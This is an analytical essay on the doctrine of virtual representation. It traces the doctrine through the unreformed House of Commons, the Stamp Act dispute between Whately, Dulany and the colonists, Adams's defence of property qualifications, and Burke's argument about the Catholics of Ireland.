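# Virtual representation and the claim that others can guard excluded groups' interests

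## What virtual representation claims and what it has to show

Virtual representation is the doctrine that people with no vote can still be represented in a legislature, because those who do vote or govern share their interests and will look after them. Its defenders used it to justify taxing the American colonists, leaving large English towns without members of Parliament, and denying women the vote. The doctrine took shape around the House of Commons before the Reform Act of 1832, and it is hard to understand without knowing something of how odd that House was.

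The House of Commons had 658 members for 389 constituencies, according to *A balancing Act?*, a historical chapter on the reform debates of 1780 to 1832. The English boroughs, each with its own rules about who could vote, returned 402 of the members. Historians estimate that about 366,000 people could vote in England and Wales on the eve of reform, according to *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote* by ECPPEC, a Newcastle University project on eighteenth-century elections. England alone had some 11.5 million people by 1820, so fewer than one person in thirty could vote, and most elections were uncontested. In the middle of the eighteenth century, the borough of Gatton had two qualified voters and sent two members to the House, the same number as the county of Yorkshire, which had 20,000 voters. Old Sarum, a deserted hill in Wiltshire, never had more than eleven voters in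 that century, according to ECPPEC's *Rotten Boroughs*.

Before 1832, Manchester and Birmingham had no members of their own. A Manchester man who owned a freehold worth forty shillings a year could vote for the members for Lancashire, but most of his neighbours could not vote at all. The History of Parliament's *Manchester* and *Birmingham* entries date both constituencies, with two seats each, to 1832. According to figures in The Open University's *Parliamentary reform*, the Reform Act raised the electorate of England and Wales only to about 650,000, or some 18 per cent of adult men. Most people in Manchester therefore still had no vote after the town gained members, and anyone who wanted to call them represented still needed the doctrine of virtual representation.

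### What a defender meant

On 1 March 1831 Lord John Russell introduced the government's reform bill in the Commons and asked members to imagine a foreign visitor who had heard about England's political freedom. A guide shows the visitor a green mound, a stone wall with three niches in it, and an empty park, and tells him that each sends two members to Parliament. The visitor then travels north and finds large trading towns that send no members.

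Sir Robert Inglis, member for Oxford University, set out most of the doctrine in a speech answering Russell. He said that a member, once elected, represented the interests of the whole empire and not only those of the place that elected him. He also argued that members legislated for people's wants and rights, which might differ from their wishes. Liverpool had two members and Manchester had none, he said, yet both were prosperous. He had never heard that Manchester suffered for lack of an advocate in the House.

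Inglis meant that whatever a member for Manchester would have defended already had defenders, not that the people of Manchester had chosen anyone. Two different arguments can support this claim, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, found both in Edmund Burke, the writer and member of Parliament usually associated with the doctrine. In the national version, members are an elite who work out what is best for the country, and Manchester benefits because it is part of the country. The other version concerns particular interests. Birmingham elects nobody, but the members for Bristol actually represent the trading interest, which Birmingham shares.

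Pitkin reads Burke as using "interests" to mean a few broad, fixed and mostly economic concerns that existed apart from the people they affected. He spoke of the agricultural interest, not the interest of farmers, and said that a town "participated in" an interest. Speakers in Parliament referred in the same way to landed, commercial, monied, professional, East India and West India interests, as *A balancing Act?* shows. Inglis's list ran from the crown and the nobility to the holders of the national debt and "the lower classes". Robert Jenkinson, a future prime minister, argued in 1792 that even boroughs under a patron's control helped the poor. He said these boroughs brought in lawyers and officers, who stood between the landed and the commercial members and had kept either side from setting corn policy to suit itself, so that bread did not become too expensive.

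These labels could obscure which of a place's inhabitants shared the interest. The "West India interest" meant the planters and merchants, and its main cause in the 1820s was defending slavery. The people whom the planters enslaved lived in the same islands and depended on the same crop, but nobody could sensibly call that interest theirs.

There was nonetheless some practice behind the theory. The historian Paul Langford, whose findings *A balancing Act?* summarises, concluded that virtual representation described the eighteenth-century Commons fairly well so far as England was concerned. Most English people lived within a few miles of property that belonged to a member. County members took up the business of towns without seats, and so did members who owned land or ran firms there. Men with commercial connections, broadly defined, made up about one member in nine before 1761 and one in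 four by 1832. (For the American colonies Langford found much less to support the claim.)

### Actual and virtual representation

Pitkin's account of representation is useful here because it does not begin with elections. She defines representing something as making it present in some sense although it is not literally there, as a map does for a city or an attorney for a client. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from the same definition and lists the four views of representation that Pitkin distinguished. The formalistic view concerns how representatives get their position and are held accountable. The symbolic view concerns what they mean to the people they represent, the descriptive view how closely they resemble those people, and the substantive view what they do on those people's behalf. It is therefore coherent to say that Manchester was absent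 from Parliament in the formal sense but present in the substantive one, though whether it was in fact present is a separate question.

Actual representation is representation by someone the represented had a vote in choosing. It gives them authorization, the power to appoint a representative, and accountability, the power to question, punish or remove one. Virtual representation is representation by someone they had no vote in choosing, which its defenders justify by the interests the two sides share. People represented this way are an excluded group, meaning that a government's decisions bind them but they have no vote in choosing it. Their guardian is whoever supposedly protects them, whether a husband, a voter or a legislator.

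Electors can have a vote and still not get the representative they want. Inglis made this point in his reply to Russell, citing a borough where 491 electors had just beaten 490, leaving the 490 under laws made by a man they had specifically rejected. He asked what becomes of them if nobody may be taxed without representation. That is a fair question for anyone who treats an election as a form of personal consent. But the 490 did have actual representation, because they took part in the choice and could try again at the next dissolution, unlike a Manchester weaver without a freehold.

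Political scientists still use a milder form of the idea. *The Avatars of Virtual Representation* (Pârvu 2010) traces it to Robert Weissberg, who argued in 1978 that another district's member may well represent a citizen's opinions better than her own member does, much as a random sample can mirror a nation although no one in it speaks for any particular person outside it. Jane Mansbridge's "surrogate representation", meaning representation by a legislator from another district, has the same structure. But the people Weissberg and Mansbridge describe have a surrogate in addition to their own votes, while an excluded group has only the surrogate. Pârvu also stresses how much Burke's version depended on elections. The member for Bristol could represent other ports because the voters of one port had elected him.

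### The argument in three premises

Stated as an argument, the doctrine needs three premises.

1. **Knowledge.** The guardian knows what the group's interests are.
2. **Motive.** Shared interest, affection, duty or fear of sanction will make the guardian act on them.
3. **Sufficiency.** A group with well-protected interests has no further complaint about lacking a vote.

The argument infers from the guardian's knowledge and motive that the guardian will protect the group, and from the sufficiency of that protection that the group has nothing to complain of. It also assumes that the guardian has enough power to be of use. This assumption needs little attention because it does little to distinguish virtual from actual representation: the member for Bristol might be outvoted, but so might a member for Birmingham.

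To illustrate the premises, suppose Parliament considers a duty on exported ironware, which Birmingham makes and Bristol ships. The member for Bristol hears from his merchants what the duty would cost the trade, and he knows they will vote him out if he lets it pass. He speaks against it, and the House rejects it. A defender of the old system can then point out that it is not obvious what a member for Birmingham would have done differently.

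Suppose the next bill regulates the workshops themselves, and the member wishes the makers well but has never been inside a forge. He supports a rule that he thinks will help them, but it closes half the small shops in the town. This is a knowledge failure, in which a guardian harms a group by misjudging what it needs or wants.

Suppose instead that the bill admits cheap foreign ironware, which Bristol would profit by importing. The member for Bristol knows the bill will harm Birmingham, but he votes for it because the people who can remove him stand to gain. This is an incentive failure, which is harm to a group because its guardian gains by neglecting it or loses nothing by doing so. Bristol and Birmingham still share an interest in trade, in the broad sense in which Burke used such words, but they no longer share an interest in this bill.

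The member understood the export duty and defeated it, but the ironmasters of Birmingham might still be aggrieved. They could admit that he served them well and still object that nobody asked them, that he could have done otherwise, and that next year they will have to hope for the same result. If that complaint has any force, sufficiency is false and the conclusion does not follow, even if Birmingham is doing well.

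The premises need different kinds of support. Knowledge and motive are claims of fact, and what guardians do can be evidence about them. Inglis's remark about Manchester's prosperity is evidence of this kind. *A balancing Act?* records another favourite point of the anti-reformers that also belongs here, that Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had sent few petitions asking for seats. Sufficiency is a moral claim about what a government owes people, and no figure for Manchester's trade could establish it. The towns' silence was a better kind of evidence for it, since it seemed to show that they did not feel the lack of a vote. According to Russell, George Canning had based his whole opposition to reform on the people's satisfaction with the system. Canning granted that the people did not choose the House of Commons and that the system was full of absurdities, but thought it unwise to change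 something that satisfied them. Russell said he had always felt the weight of that argument, but in 1831 he replied that the people were no longer satisfied.

The motive premise also assumes more than it might seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge distinguishes two ways of getting a representative to do what the represented want. In the sanctions model, they assume that his interests conflict with theirs, so they watch him and punish him. In the selection model, they look for someone who already wants what they want, then mostly leave him alone. An excluded group cannot vote its guardian out, so any sanction has to come from others, such as the merchants of Bristol, or from outside the electoral system. The doctrine needs the kind of guardian the selection model describes, even though the group did not choose him.

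### Three ideas easily mistaken for it

The most common confusion about virtual representation comes from Burke. In November 1774 he had just won a seat at Bristol, and his fellow member had told the voters that their instructions ought to bind their representatives. Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He said that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and put their interest before his own, but that he owed them his judgment and would betray them if he gave it up to their opinion. Government was a matter of reason, he argued, and it made no sense for one set of men to deliberate and another to decide, perhaps three hundred miles from the debate. He told the voters that the man they had chosen "is not member of Bristol, but he is a member of parliament".

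This is a theory of the trustee, an elected representative who follows his own judgment. The voters of Bristol had authorized Burke and could remove him, and, as Pârvu notes, they did not re-elect him. Trusteeship concerns how much freedom a representative has after people choose him, while virtual representation concerns people who never chose him. A virtual representative might still follow those people's wishes exactly, for instance by taking up a petition from a town without a seat and voting as it asks. The two ideas became confused because defenders of the unreformed House used trusteeship to support virtual representation. If every member serves the whole nation, it seems to matter less which part of the nation elected him.

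Descriptive representation is representation by someone who shares the group's characteristics or experience. Burke's vocabulary can cause confusion between this and virtual representation, because he called a class of people who share a condition, such as the Catholics of Ireland, a "description". To represent a Birmingham nailmaker virtually, the member for Bristol had to gain and lose by the same measures as the nailmaker, but did not have to resemble him. Resemblance may well help a guardian know what a group needs, so it can be evidence for the knowledge premise. But it does not give the group a vote, and a group that has the vote may choose someone quite unlike itself.

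The third idea is guardianship of those who cannot judge for themselves, such as infants. Saward, in *The representative claim*, mentions several writers who have used stewardship and virtual representation to bring future generations and non-human nature into politics. None of these could cast a vote if offered one, so a guardian does not displace their judgment. A Manchester mill owner, however, could judge his own affairs, and defenders of virtual representation argued that he lost nothing by having no say. They did not always keep to this argument. Pitkin quotes Burke's view that the mass of people were not made "to think or act without guidance and direction". That is an argument from incapacity, and if it held, it would hold whether or not rulers and ruled had any interests in common. The word "guardian", as applied to a voter or a member of Parliament, does not imply that the people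 he guards are incapable of judging for themselves.

### What ties the guardian to the group

Disputes over the doctrine differ mainly in what is supposed to bind the guardian to the group. In the quarrel over American taxation, it was a shared burden. A voter who pays the same tax as a nonvoter cannot overburden him without also hurting himself. Burke, in a letter of 1792 about the Catholics of Ireland, asked for fellow feeling as well as common interest. James Mill, the utilitarian philosopher, held that one person's interests could be contained in another's, as he thought a woman's were in those of her father or husband, which would leave the guardian no separate interests to neglect. Opponents of women's suffrage looked to the household, in which a man's vote counted as his family's and so supposedly represented his wife, who did not vote herself.

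## Whether Parliament represented the American colonists

In March 1765 Parliament passed the Stamp Act, which taxed legal papers, newspapers, playing cards and dice in the American colonies to help pay for the troops Britain kept there. Admiralty courts, which sat without juries, would try anyone who evaded it, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Stamp Act* (2024). The colonies elected no members of Parliament. Both sides in the dispute that followed accepted that Parliament could tax British subjects only with their consent, given through representatives, but they disagreed about whether the colonists had any representatives there.

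### Whately's case for the tax

Thomas Whately was private secretary to George Grenville, the prime minister responsible for the Stamp Act, and helped to draft it, according to Liberty Fund's *Thomas Whately and National Affection in Politics*. In his pamphlet *The Regulations Lately Made* (1765), he argued that the tax was fair before discussing whether it was constitutional. He said that Britain had incurred the heaviest part of its national debt in a war to protect the colonies, and that even the poorest cottager in Britain paid duties on what he consumed. He added that the colonies would pay only part of the cost of their own defence, and that the tax would not drain them of coin because the government would spend the money in America.

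Whately argued that nine tenths of the people of Britain, like the colonists, did not choose members of Parliament. The right to vote depended on particular kinds of property and particular places. Land held by lease, or by copyhold (under the custom of a manor), gave its holder no vote, and neither did money. Whately's list of people without votes included the merchants of London, the holders of government debt, the East India Company and the inhabitants of Leeds, Halifax, Birmingham and Manchester. It also included women and minors, however much freehold land they owned. Parliament taxed all these people, and nobody supposed that it did so without their consent. Whately said the colonists were in exactly the same situation.

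The comparison only helps if Britain's non-voters were really represented. Whately thought they were, because each member sat for the Commons of Great Britain as a whole and had a duty to put its rights and interests above any advantage to his own borough. Otherwise, he said, Old Sarum would enjoy privileges that Birmingham and Manchester lacked. He applied the same reasoning to voters, writing that of British subjects "none are actually, all are virtually represented". A tax bound voters, he argued, because the majority of the House had agreed to it, whatever their own member thought.

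Some colonists replied that their own assemblies already represented them. Whately answered that Londoners had a Common Council to make local laws and still came under Parliament, and he saw nothing absurd in having two sets of representatives. He also thought the colonists should not want to be exempt, because they could expect a Parliament that did not represent them to consider their interests only as "subservient to those of Great Britain". Whately, who defended the tax, was conceding that a legislature neglects people it does not represent. His argument therefore depended on whether members would still follow their duty to the whole when Britain and America wanted different things.

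Soame Jenyns, a member of Parliament and of the Board of Trade and Plantations, used the comparison with Manchester against his opponents in *The Objections to the Taxation of our American Colonies* (1765). He said he could not see how common sense supported the idea that a man without a vote had a representative, but he would accept it on the authority of Locke and other great men. He then asked why this "imaginary representation" could travel three hundred miles but not three thousand. (Burke mocked the same idea in 1775, asking whether virtual representation crossed the Atlantic more easily than it reached Wales.) Jenyns's argument did not depend on the doctrine being true, because his opponents had to explain either how Boston differed from Manchester, if Manchester was represented, or why Manchester paid taxes if it was not.

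A colonist could answer him by finding a relevant difference between Manchester and Boston, or by agreeing that Manchester also had a grievance. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, took the first approach.

### Dulany's reply

In *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* (1765), Dulany complained that none of his opponents had explained what "virtual representation" meant, so he worked out the best explanation he could from their examples. His version is better than theirs.

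Dulany began with the leaseholders, the merchants and the people of Birmingham. They were not personally incapable of voting, and they could acquire the right. Each group already contained a good number of voters, and most contained members of Parliament, so a tax that oppressed the group's non-voters would oppress voters and members too. "The one can't be injured, and the other indemnified," he wrote. He also pointed out that if Parliament did not tax these people, nobody would, and they would enjoy the benefits of government without paying for them. He was therefore willing to say that British non-voters had a "double or virtual representation", because the voter represented his non-voting neighbour when he voted, and the member he elected represented them both.

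This gives a "shared-burden" test of when virtual representation works. Non-voters are safe from an oppressive tax when the people who impose it cannot avoid paying it themselves. The test only requires voters and members to dislike paying taxes, not to be public-spirited, so it is a much safer basis for the motive premise than Whately's appeal to duty.

Dulany then applied the test to America. However much land a colonist owned, he could not vote for a member of Parliament without moving to Britain, because voters had to vote in person. The colonies had assemblies with full power to tax them, so an exemption from Parliament's taxes would not leave them untaxed. A tax on America might cost English voters nothing. Dulany warned that measures which oppressed the colonies could even become popular in England, because people there expected them to bring relief.

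Dulany knew that the other side would appeal to trade. He agreed that Britain and the colonies had allied interests and that an injury to the colonies would eventually hurt Britain. But he argued that this harm was remote, and that a voter could see it only by following a chain of reasoning that few people had the time or patience for. He called the connection "a knot too infirm to be relied on", especially against the immediate prospect of lower taxes.

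Jenyns's own pamphlet gives some support to Dulany's suspicion. Whately had assured his readers that the government would spend the revenue in America, but Jenyns recommended the tax partly because it would help Britain reduce its "enormous debt". He also mocked giving the colonies seats in Parliament, saying it would be cheaper "for us to pay their army, than their orators". Jenyns was one man and he liked to tease, so his pamphlet cannot establish why the House voted as it did. Still, on Whately's theory he was one of the colonists' representatives, and he was promoting the tax to British readers as a way to relieve their own burden.

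Dulany found a precedent in the reign of Edward III. In 1361 the king wanted help with Ireland from English subjects who owned land there, so he summoned those landowners. He told the women among them to send deputies to consent on their behalf. Dulany said that a general tax would have bound these women through their virtual representatives, but that a demand aimed at them in particular required their own consent. If he was right about why the king summoned them, medieval practice already followed something like his test.

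### The same sum raised in two ways

The argument is easier to check with invented numbers. Suppose that Britain has 1,000,000 households, of which 100,000 include a voter, and that the colonies have 250,000 households. Parliament wants £100,000 a year for troops in America. It can raise the money through an equal duty on every household in either Britain or the colonies. There are twenty shillings in a pound.

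| Who pays | Duty on Britain alone | Duty on the colonies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each British household with a voter | 2 shillings | nothing |
| Each British household without a voter | 2 shillings | nothing |
| Each colonial household | nothing | 8 shillings |
| All voting households together | £10,000 | nothing |

Voting households pay only a tenth of the British duty. That does not matter to their non-voting neighbours, because Parliament cannot take another shilling from a non-voter without also taking one from a voter. Suppose the troops are worth 1 shilling a year to each British household. The voter would pay 2 shillings for them, so he tells his member to oppose the plan, as his non-voting neighbour would want.

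Under the colonial duty, the voter gets a shilling's worth of troops for nothing, so he favours them. Suppose the troops are worth 3 shillings to each colonial household, which pays 8. They are then worth £87,500 to voters and colonists combined, but cost £100,000. A member who supports them does what his voters want but wastes money overall. If he doubles the force, each colonial household pays 16 shillings and his voters still pay nothing. The duty changes his motive, even though his character, his theory of representation and his feelings about America stay the same.

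Britain had stamp duties too, and Whately recommended the American one partly because of Britain's long experience with them. A defender of the Stamp Act could cite these duties, but they did not meet the test of whether the same vote changes both burdens, because Parliament could raise the American duty and leave the British one alone.

The test also has a limit that Dulany did not discuss. Suppose Parliament spreads the £100,000 over all 1,250,000 households, at about 1 shilling and 7 pence each. British voters will still refuse, because the troops are worth only 1 shilling to them, even though the colonists would gladly pay for troops worth 3 shillings to them. A shared burden stops voters from overtaxing the excluded group, but it gives them no reason to buy what that group needs unless the benefits match as well.

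### Consent through representatives one has chosen

James Otis, a Massachusetts lawyer, had a stronger objection than Dulany's. In *The Rights of the British Colonies Asserted and Proved* (1764), he acknowledged Parliament as "the supreme legislative of the kingdom and its dominions", but held that taxing people without representation took away one of their essential rights as freemen. The National Constitution Center's *no taxation without representation* quotes him as writing that such taxation, if continued, amounted to "an entire disfranchisement of every civil right". In 1765 he said that if towns as considerable as Manchester and Birmingham had no representation, they ought to have it. Otis thus accepted Jenyns's comparison but used it to argue against the British system, while Dulany was willing to leave Manchester unrepresented.

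In June 1765 the Massachusetts House, on Otis's motion, proposed a joint meeting of the colonies, according to the University of Groningen's *Resolutions of the Stamp Act Congress*. Twenty-seven delegates from nine colonies met in New York in October. In the declarations printed in Liberty Fund's *1765: Resolutions of the Stamp Act Congress*, they said it was essential to a people's freedom that they not be taxed without their consent, "given personally, or by their Representatives". They also said that the colonists' only representatives were those the colonists themselves had chosen in the colonies.

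The delegates' objection differs from Dulany's, although he also wrote about consent. Suppose Parliament had promised to take a shilling from every British household for every shilling it took from a colonial one. Dulany would have lost his main reason for saying that British voters could not guard the colonists' interests, but the delegates' objection would have stood, because the colonists still would not have chosen anyone who voted for the tax. The delegates treated consent as something a people is owed because it is free, however well its guardians behave.

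The Virginia House of Burgesses had combined the two kinds of argument earlier in 1765. In resolutions that Liberty Fund prints alongside the Congress's, the burgesses also claimed a right to consent, but they gave practical reasons for it. They said that only the people or their chosen representatives could know what taxes the people could bear and how best to raise them, and that those representatives "must themselves be affected by every Tax". These are objections to the knowledge premise and the motive premise.

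The objection about knowledge had some force. Whately admitted that the colonies' ability to pay was "not yet sufficiently known", but recommended the tax anyway. He was confident that enough cash would stay in circulation because the government would spend the proceeds in America. The delegates in New York replied that coin was already so scarce that paying the duties would be "absolutely impracticable". Parliament repealed the tax when it had hardly taken effect, so nobody learned who was right. But a colonial member could have raised the question before the vote. Dulany noted in his preface that English voters had notice of a bill that concerned them and could point out its dangers while Parliament was still considering it.

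### Why the Congress did not ask for seats

The delegates ruled out electing colonial representatives to Parliament as a remedy. They said the colonists were not represented in the House of Commons and "from their local Circumstances cannot be". But at least one colonist, Otis, had thought colonial seats a reasonable idea in 1764.

Distance was one difficulty, since a member for Massachusetts could not have asked his constituents across the Atlantic about a new bill and had an answer in time to use it. Seats would also have disadvantaged the colonists. Jenyns observed that colonial members might make the tax "just and legal", which the delegates wanted to avoid. He had also shown, without meaning to, how little a few members might achieve. His example of people taxed against their representatives' wishes was the English cider-making counties, whose own members had failed to stop a duty on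 cider in 1763. A handful of Americans in a House of several hundred could have expected similar treatment, and the colonists would then have had to accept the result as something they had consented to.

The complaint about taxation without representation had become an argument over which legislature could tax the colonists, not a request for representation in Parliament. If only their chosen representatives could tax them, and they could never have members in Parliament, then only the colonial assemblies had that power.

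That raised the question of whether Parliament's other laws bound the colonies. The delegates had disagreed over how far to acknowledge Parliament's authority. Their petition to the Commons, reproduced in the Maryland State Archives' *Proceedings and Acts of the General Assembly, 1764-1765*, acknowledged "all due Subordination" to it. Whately had already attacked this position. He said no law could bind British subjects without their representatives' consent, so a colonist who rejected the stamp duty for lack of consent should also reject the laws that regulated his trade. The colonies had lived under those laws for generations.

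Dulany argued that Parliament could regulate colonial trade, even through duties that happened to bring in money, because the colonies depended on Britain. But it could not impose an internal tax solely to raise revenue. This was at least arguable as constitutional law, since the Commons granted taxes as a gift from the people it represented and could hardly give away other people's property. However, his own test does not support the distinction. Parliament could write a trade regulation that enriched British manufacturers at the colonists' expense, and British voters would share that burden no more than they shared the stamp duty. James Wilson, a Pennsylvania lawyer, looked for a boundary between the two powers while writing *Considerations on the Nature and Extent of the Legislative Authority of the British Parliament* (1774) and concluded that there was none. Whately was right about the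 logic, though he had hoped it would lead the colonists to accept the tax.

### Repeal and the Declaratory Act

Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in March 1766. Colonists had attacked and threatened the people meant to enforce it, and had stopped buying British goods. British merchants who traded with America petitioned for repeal, and in the repealing act Parliament cited the harm the tax might do to Britain's commerce.

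A defender of virtual representation could claim this as a success, since the merchants shared the colonists' interest in trade, Parliament listened to them, and they got the tax withdrawn. But they acted after the colonists' boycott had hurt their own business. Dulany had said that British voters would not notice an injury to America because its effects on them were too remote. He had hoped for something like the boycott, which made those effects immediate, when he urged Americans to wear leather, flax and wool they had made themselves. The boycott let colonists apply pressure that they could not apply by voting, but a group with no trade to withhold could not have done the same.

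On the day it repealed the stamp duty, Parliament also passed the Declaratory Act, asserting a right to make laws binding the colonies "in all cases whatsoever". It had conceded nothing about its power to impose another tax, and in 1767 it placed new duties on the colonists' imports of glass, paper, paint and tea. The repeal could satisfy someone who only wanted protection from the stamp duty, but it left the complaint of anyone who held the Congress's view of consent unresolved.

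### The colonists' own non-voters

The colonial assemblies also governed people who could not vote for them. By May 1776 people in Massachusetts were considering a new form of government. James Sullivan, later the state's governor, wrote to Elbridge Gerry, a fellow politician, that every member of a society had a right to consent to its laws and, without that right, owed them no obedience. Yet many men in Massachusetts had always had too little property to vote. Under the law, they were supposed to have given their consent, and Sullivan called such suppositions "blinders, and Shackles". He wanted everyone "out of wardship" to have a say in making laws, with property counting only in grants of money.

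John Adams answered Sullivan from the Continental Congress on 26 May, in a letter printed in volume 4 of the *Papers of John Adams*. Adams agreed that the consent of the people was the only moral foundation of government. But he asked how far Sullivan meant to carry the principle, and where men got the right to govern women without their consent. He supposed Sullivan would exclude women because they lacked experience of public business and had children to look after, and would exclude children because they had no judgment or will of their own. Adams thought the same reasons applied to men without property, because they knew too little about public affairs and voted as they were told by whoever fed, clothed and employed them.

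Sullivan had argued that criminal laws affect people without property as much as they affect the rich. Adams agreed, but replied that these laws also affect women and children, so the same argument that gave poor men the vote would give it to women. He warned Sullivan not to reopen the question, because women would demand a vote, then boys between twelve and twenty-one, then every man without a farthing.

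Adams meant this as a reason to leave the property qualification alone. It works only on readers who are already certain that women should not vote. Anyone less certain can use the same reasoning to conclude that both women and poor men have a good claim to vote.

Adams did not rely on virtual representation when he defended the property qualification to Sullivan. Instead of claiming that men of property shared the interests of the poor and would guard them, he argued that the poor could not judge for themselves and were too dependent on others to vote freely. British ministers could not easily have used either argument against the colonists, who had been running their own assemblies for generations. So Adams could reject Parliament's claim and still defend the property qualification without contradicting himself, provided that he was right about poor men and women. In the letter he offered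 little evidence for his view of them beyond the frailty of the human heart.

Dulany's position is harder to extend to women. Whately had included them among the British non-voters, however much freehold land they owned. Dulany left them out when he restated the list. He had to, because he then said the people on it were under "no personal incapacity" to become voters, which was not true of women. A tax on a family's land might still pass his test, since the husband would pay it too. But a law that gave a husband control of his wife's property would not, because it burdened women and benefited the voters.

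Adams's wife Abigail had already asked him that spring to "remember the ladies" in the new laws. He replied that men knew better than to repeal their "masculine systems". He assured her that these were "little more than theory", as the Journal of the American Revolution's *How Did John Adams Respond to Abigail's "Remember the Ladies"?* (2020) records. A British minister could have made the same claim about the Declaratory Act in 1766.

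The position of enslaved people was far worse. About two in five Virginians were enslaved. The burgesses who wanted taxes to be imposed only by representatives who "must themselves be affected" also passed the laws under which their neighbours bought, sold and whipped these people. No burgess could suffer under those laws, and many made their living from them. By Dulany's test, representation failed more completely here than under the Stamp Act, which at least took the same money from every colonist who bought the same stamped paper. Whately and Dulany had both used "slavery" to mean living under a government in which one had no share. Otis applied the principle more widely, holding that all men, white or black, were born free by the law of nature. He was more guarded about women. He asked whether they were not born as free as men, but this was one of several questions he attributed to opponents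 of government by compact and repeated "without offering my own sentiments upon them", according to the text reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Week 5*. Adams did not mention the enslaved when he listed for Sullivan the people who might come forward to claim a vote.

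## Burke's conditions and the Catholics of Ireland

Burke gave his fullest definition of virtual representation in a letter arguing that most of the people of Ireland did not have it. In 1791 Ireland had its own Parliament in Dublin, under the same king as Great Britain, and only Protestants could vote for its members or sit in it. According to the editor's notes to *Select Works of Edmund Burke* (1999), an act of 1691 kept Catholics out of the Irish Parliament, and an act of 1728 took away their votes. By Burke's figures, Ireland had two million Catholics and six or seven hundred thousand Protestants.

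Sir Hercules Langrishe sat in that Parliament for a borough he more or less owned. In December 1791 he wrote to Burke, an old friend, about a plan that apparently would let some Catholics vote. Parliament had already repealed some of the penal laws, which restricted Catholics' property, education and professions, and a Catholic Committee was petitioning for more relief. Some Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the established one, were meanwhile courting Catholics with the offer of a far wider franchise. Langrishe thought Catholics should enjoy everything "under the state" but should not be part of it, because the state was Protestant. Burke's *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland*, dated 3 January 1792, was his answer. It came out in Dublin in February, and Burke then had it published in London as *A Letter from the Right Hon. Edmund Burke, M.P.*

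Burke agreed that a country might keep whole classes of people out of high office without enslaving them. But he thought voting was different, because the franchise belonged to a subject simply as a subject. England had barred Protestant Dissenters from public posts under the test acts but had left their right to vote intact. So even if Catholics should not govern, Langrishe needed a further argument to show that they should not vote. He could have argued that Protestant members already represented them, but Burke set out to show that this was false.

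### Interests and sympathy

Burke wrote that virtual representation requires "a communion of interests, and a sympathy in feelings and desires" between a group and the trustees who speak for it, even though the group did not choose them.

The first condition resembles Dulany's condition for taxes, that the same measures should help or hurt both sides. The second condition, sympathy, is more demanding. A landlord and his Catholic tenants may both do well when wheat prices are high, yet the landlord may despise the tenants and have no idea what they care about. Since it is hard to share people's desires without knowing what they are, the sympathy condition supports the knowledge premise as well as the motive premise. Neither condition supports the sufficiency premise, and Burke remarks elsewhere in the letter that mild masters are still masters.

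Burke thought that virtual representation was "in many cases, even better than the actual". Voters may choose badly, or circumstances may change after the election, so that their member no longer serves the purpose they chose him for. Common interest and common sentiment, he said, are rarely mistaken. Suppose that a port elects a man because he buys the voters beer, and he has no interest in shipping. A shipowner who sits for an inland borough will still defend the port's trade because it is also his own.

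The comparison is not quite fair, because Burke counts the faults of elections but assumes that a common interest has none. The shipowner may sell his ships or buy a share in a foreign rival, and the people of the port cannot then dismiss him. Burke seems to have seen a difficulty of this kind, because he immediately added a limit. He wrote that virtual representation cannot last long or be relied on without "a substratum in the actual", and that the member must have some relation to the constituent.

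Burke did not say how much actual representation virtual representation requires. Pârvu reads him as requiring that the group itself elect members somewhere. Burke's remedy suggests a lower requirement, since he was discussing votes for Catholics, not seats, and expected those votes to change very few results. It seems to have been enough for him that some Catholics could vote, so that candidates would have to deal with them. Dulany had also looked for voters within the group, but he relied on their dislike of taxes they would have to pay themselves, while Burke relied on the ties that form between people who keep needing favours from each other.

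### Why Irish Catholics had no virtual representation

The situation of Irish Catholics met neither condition. Burke said the law had given unlimited power over them to an "adverse description", meaning a hostile class of people, because that class was hostile. The penal laws had divided the country into two bodies with no common interest or sympathy. One was to have all the votes, property and education, and the other was to draw water and cut turf for it. Burke thought pride, jealousy and suspicion would often lead Protestants to treat Catholics badly even when they had nothing to gain by it.

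Burke's main example was the disturbances in parts of Ireland from 1761 to 1766. VoegelinView's *The True Sense of the People*, an essay on Burke and representation, connects his view of the Catholic vote with the Whiteboys, rural protesters of the 1760s who levelled ditches, maimed cattle and burned barns in defence of tenants' rights. According to Burke, the authorities turned ordinary crimes into a conspiracy against the state. A Catholic of property and good character could not easily be suspected of maiming cattle, but he could be charged with conspiracy. Burke blamed Catholics' lack of any hold on the candidates for election, who he said "neither loved, nor respected, nor feared them", rather than any of the penal laws that Parliament had since repealed.

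Repealing more penal laws would therefore not have solved the problem. As long as Catholics could not vote, candidates had nothing to fear from them and so had no incentive to guard their interests.

Burke believed that the same thing happened with land. An act of 1768 required a general election every eight years, and he had reason to think that several landlords had since refused to let land to Catholics at all. A Protestant tenant could bring his landlord a vote as well as rent, so a landlord who wanted influence in the county would choose him over a Catholic who offered the same money. Shopkeepers and publicans without votes were at a similar disadvantage. Dulany had thought that having voters for neighbours protected non-voters, but on Burke's account it made Catholics worse off.

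This evidence has weaknesses. Burke admitted that it would be neither easy nor proper to give specific evidence for his claim about landlords, and he was writing about the 1760s from memory. He was also not a neutral witness, since his mother was a Catholic and his father had conformed to the established church to practise law, as the foreword to the *Select Works* records. But the incentive he described was real, and Langrishe, who knew Irish elections first-hand, was well placed to correct him if he was wrong.

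The two groups also hardly knew each other. Burke was sure that thousands of people in Ireland had never talked to a Catholic except to ask the way or to speak to the gardener's workmen. He remembered a man, in many respects a good one, who advertised for a blacksmith and required that he be a Protestant. Even a well-meaning Protestant member would have had trouble knowing what Catholics wanted.

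Some countries confined power to a few and remained stable. In Venice, which Burke contrasted with Ireland, only nobles could hold the great offices of state. They kept out of trade and manufacture, so commoners could grow rich in those fields, and the exclusion from office applied to all commoners. The Protestants of Ireland were too numerous to be an aristocracy. Many were tradesmen and servants who competed with Catholic tradesmen and servants for work and also had power over them. Burke called this a "plebeian oligarchy" and did not believe any people would put up with it for long.

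### What a few votes would do

Burke expected the franchise to work through repeated dealings. A candidate asks a Catholic freeholder for his vote, and the freeholder later asks him for help once he is a member. Gratitude may fade, Burke said, but frequent requests for favours renew it, and the two sides learn to pay each other some attention, or at least become acquainted. He thought a "hideous mask" would then come off and people would see each other as they were.

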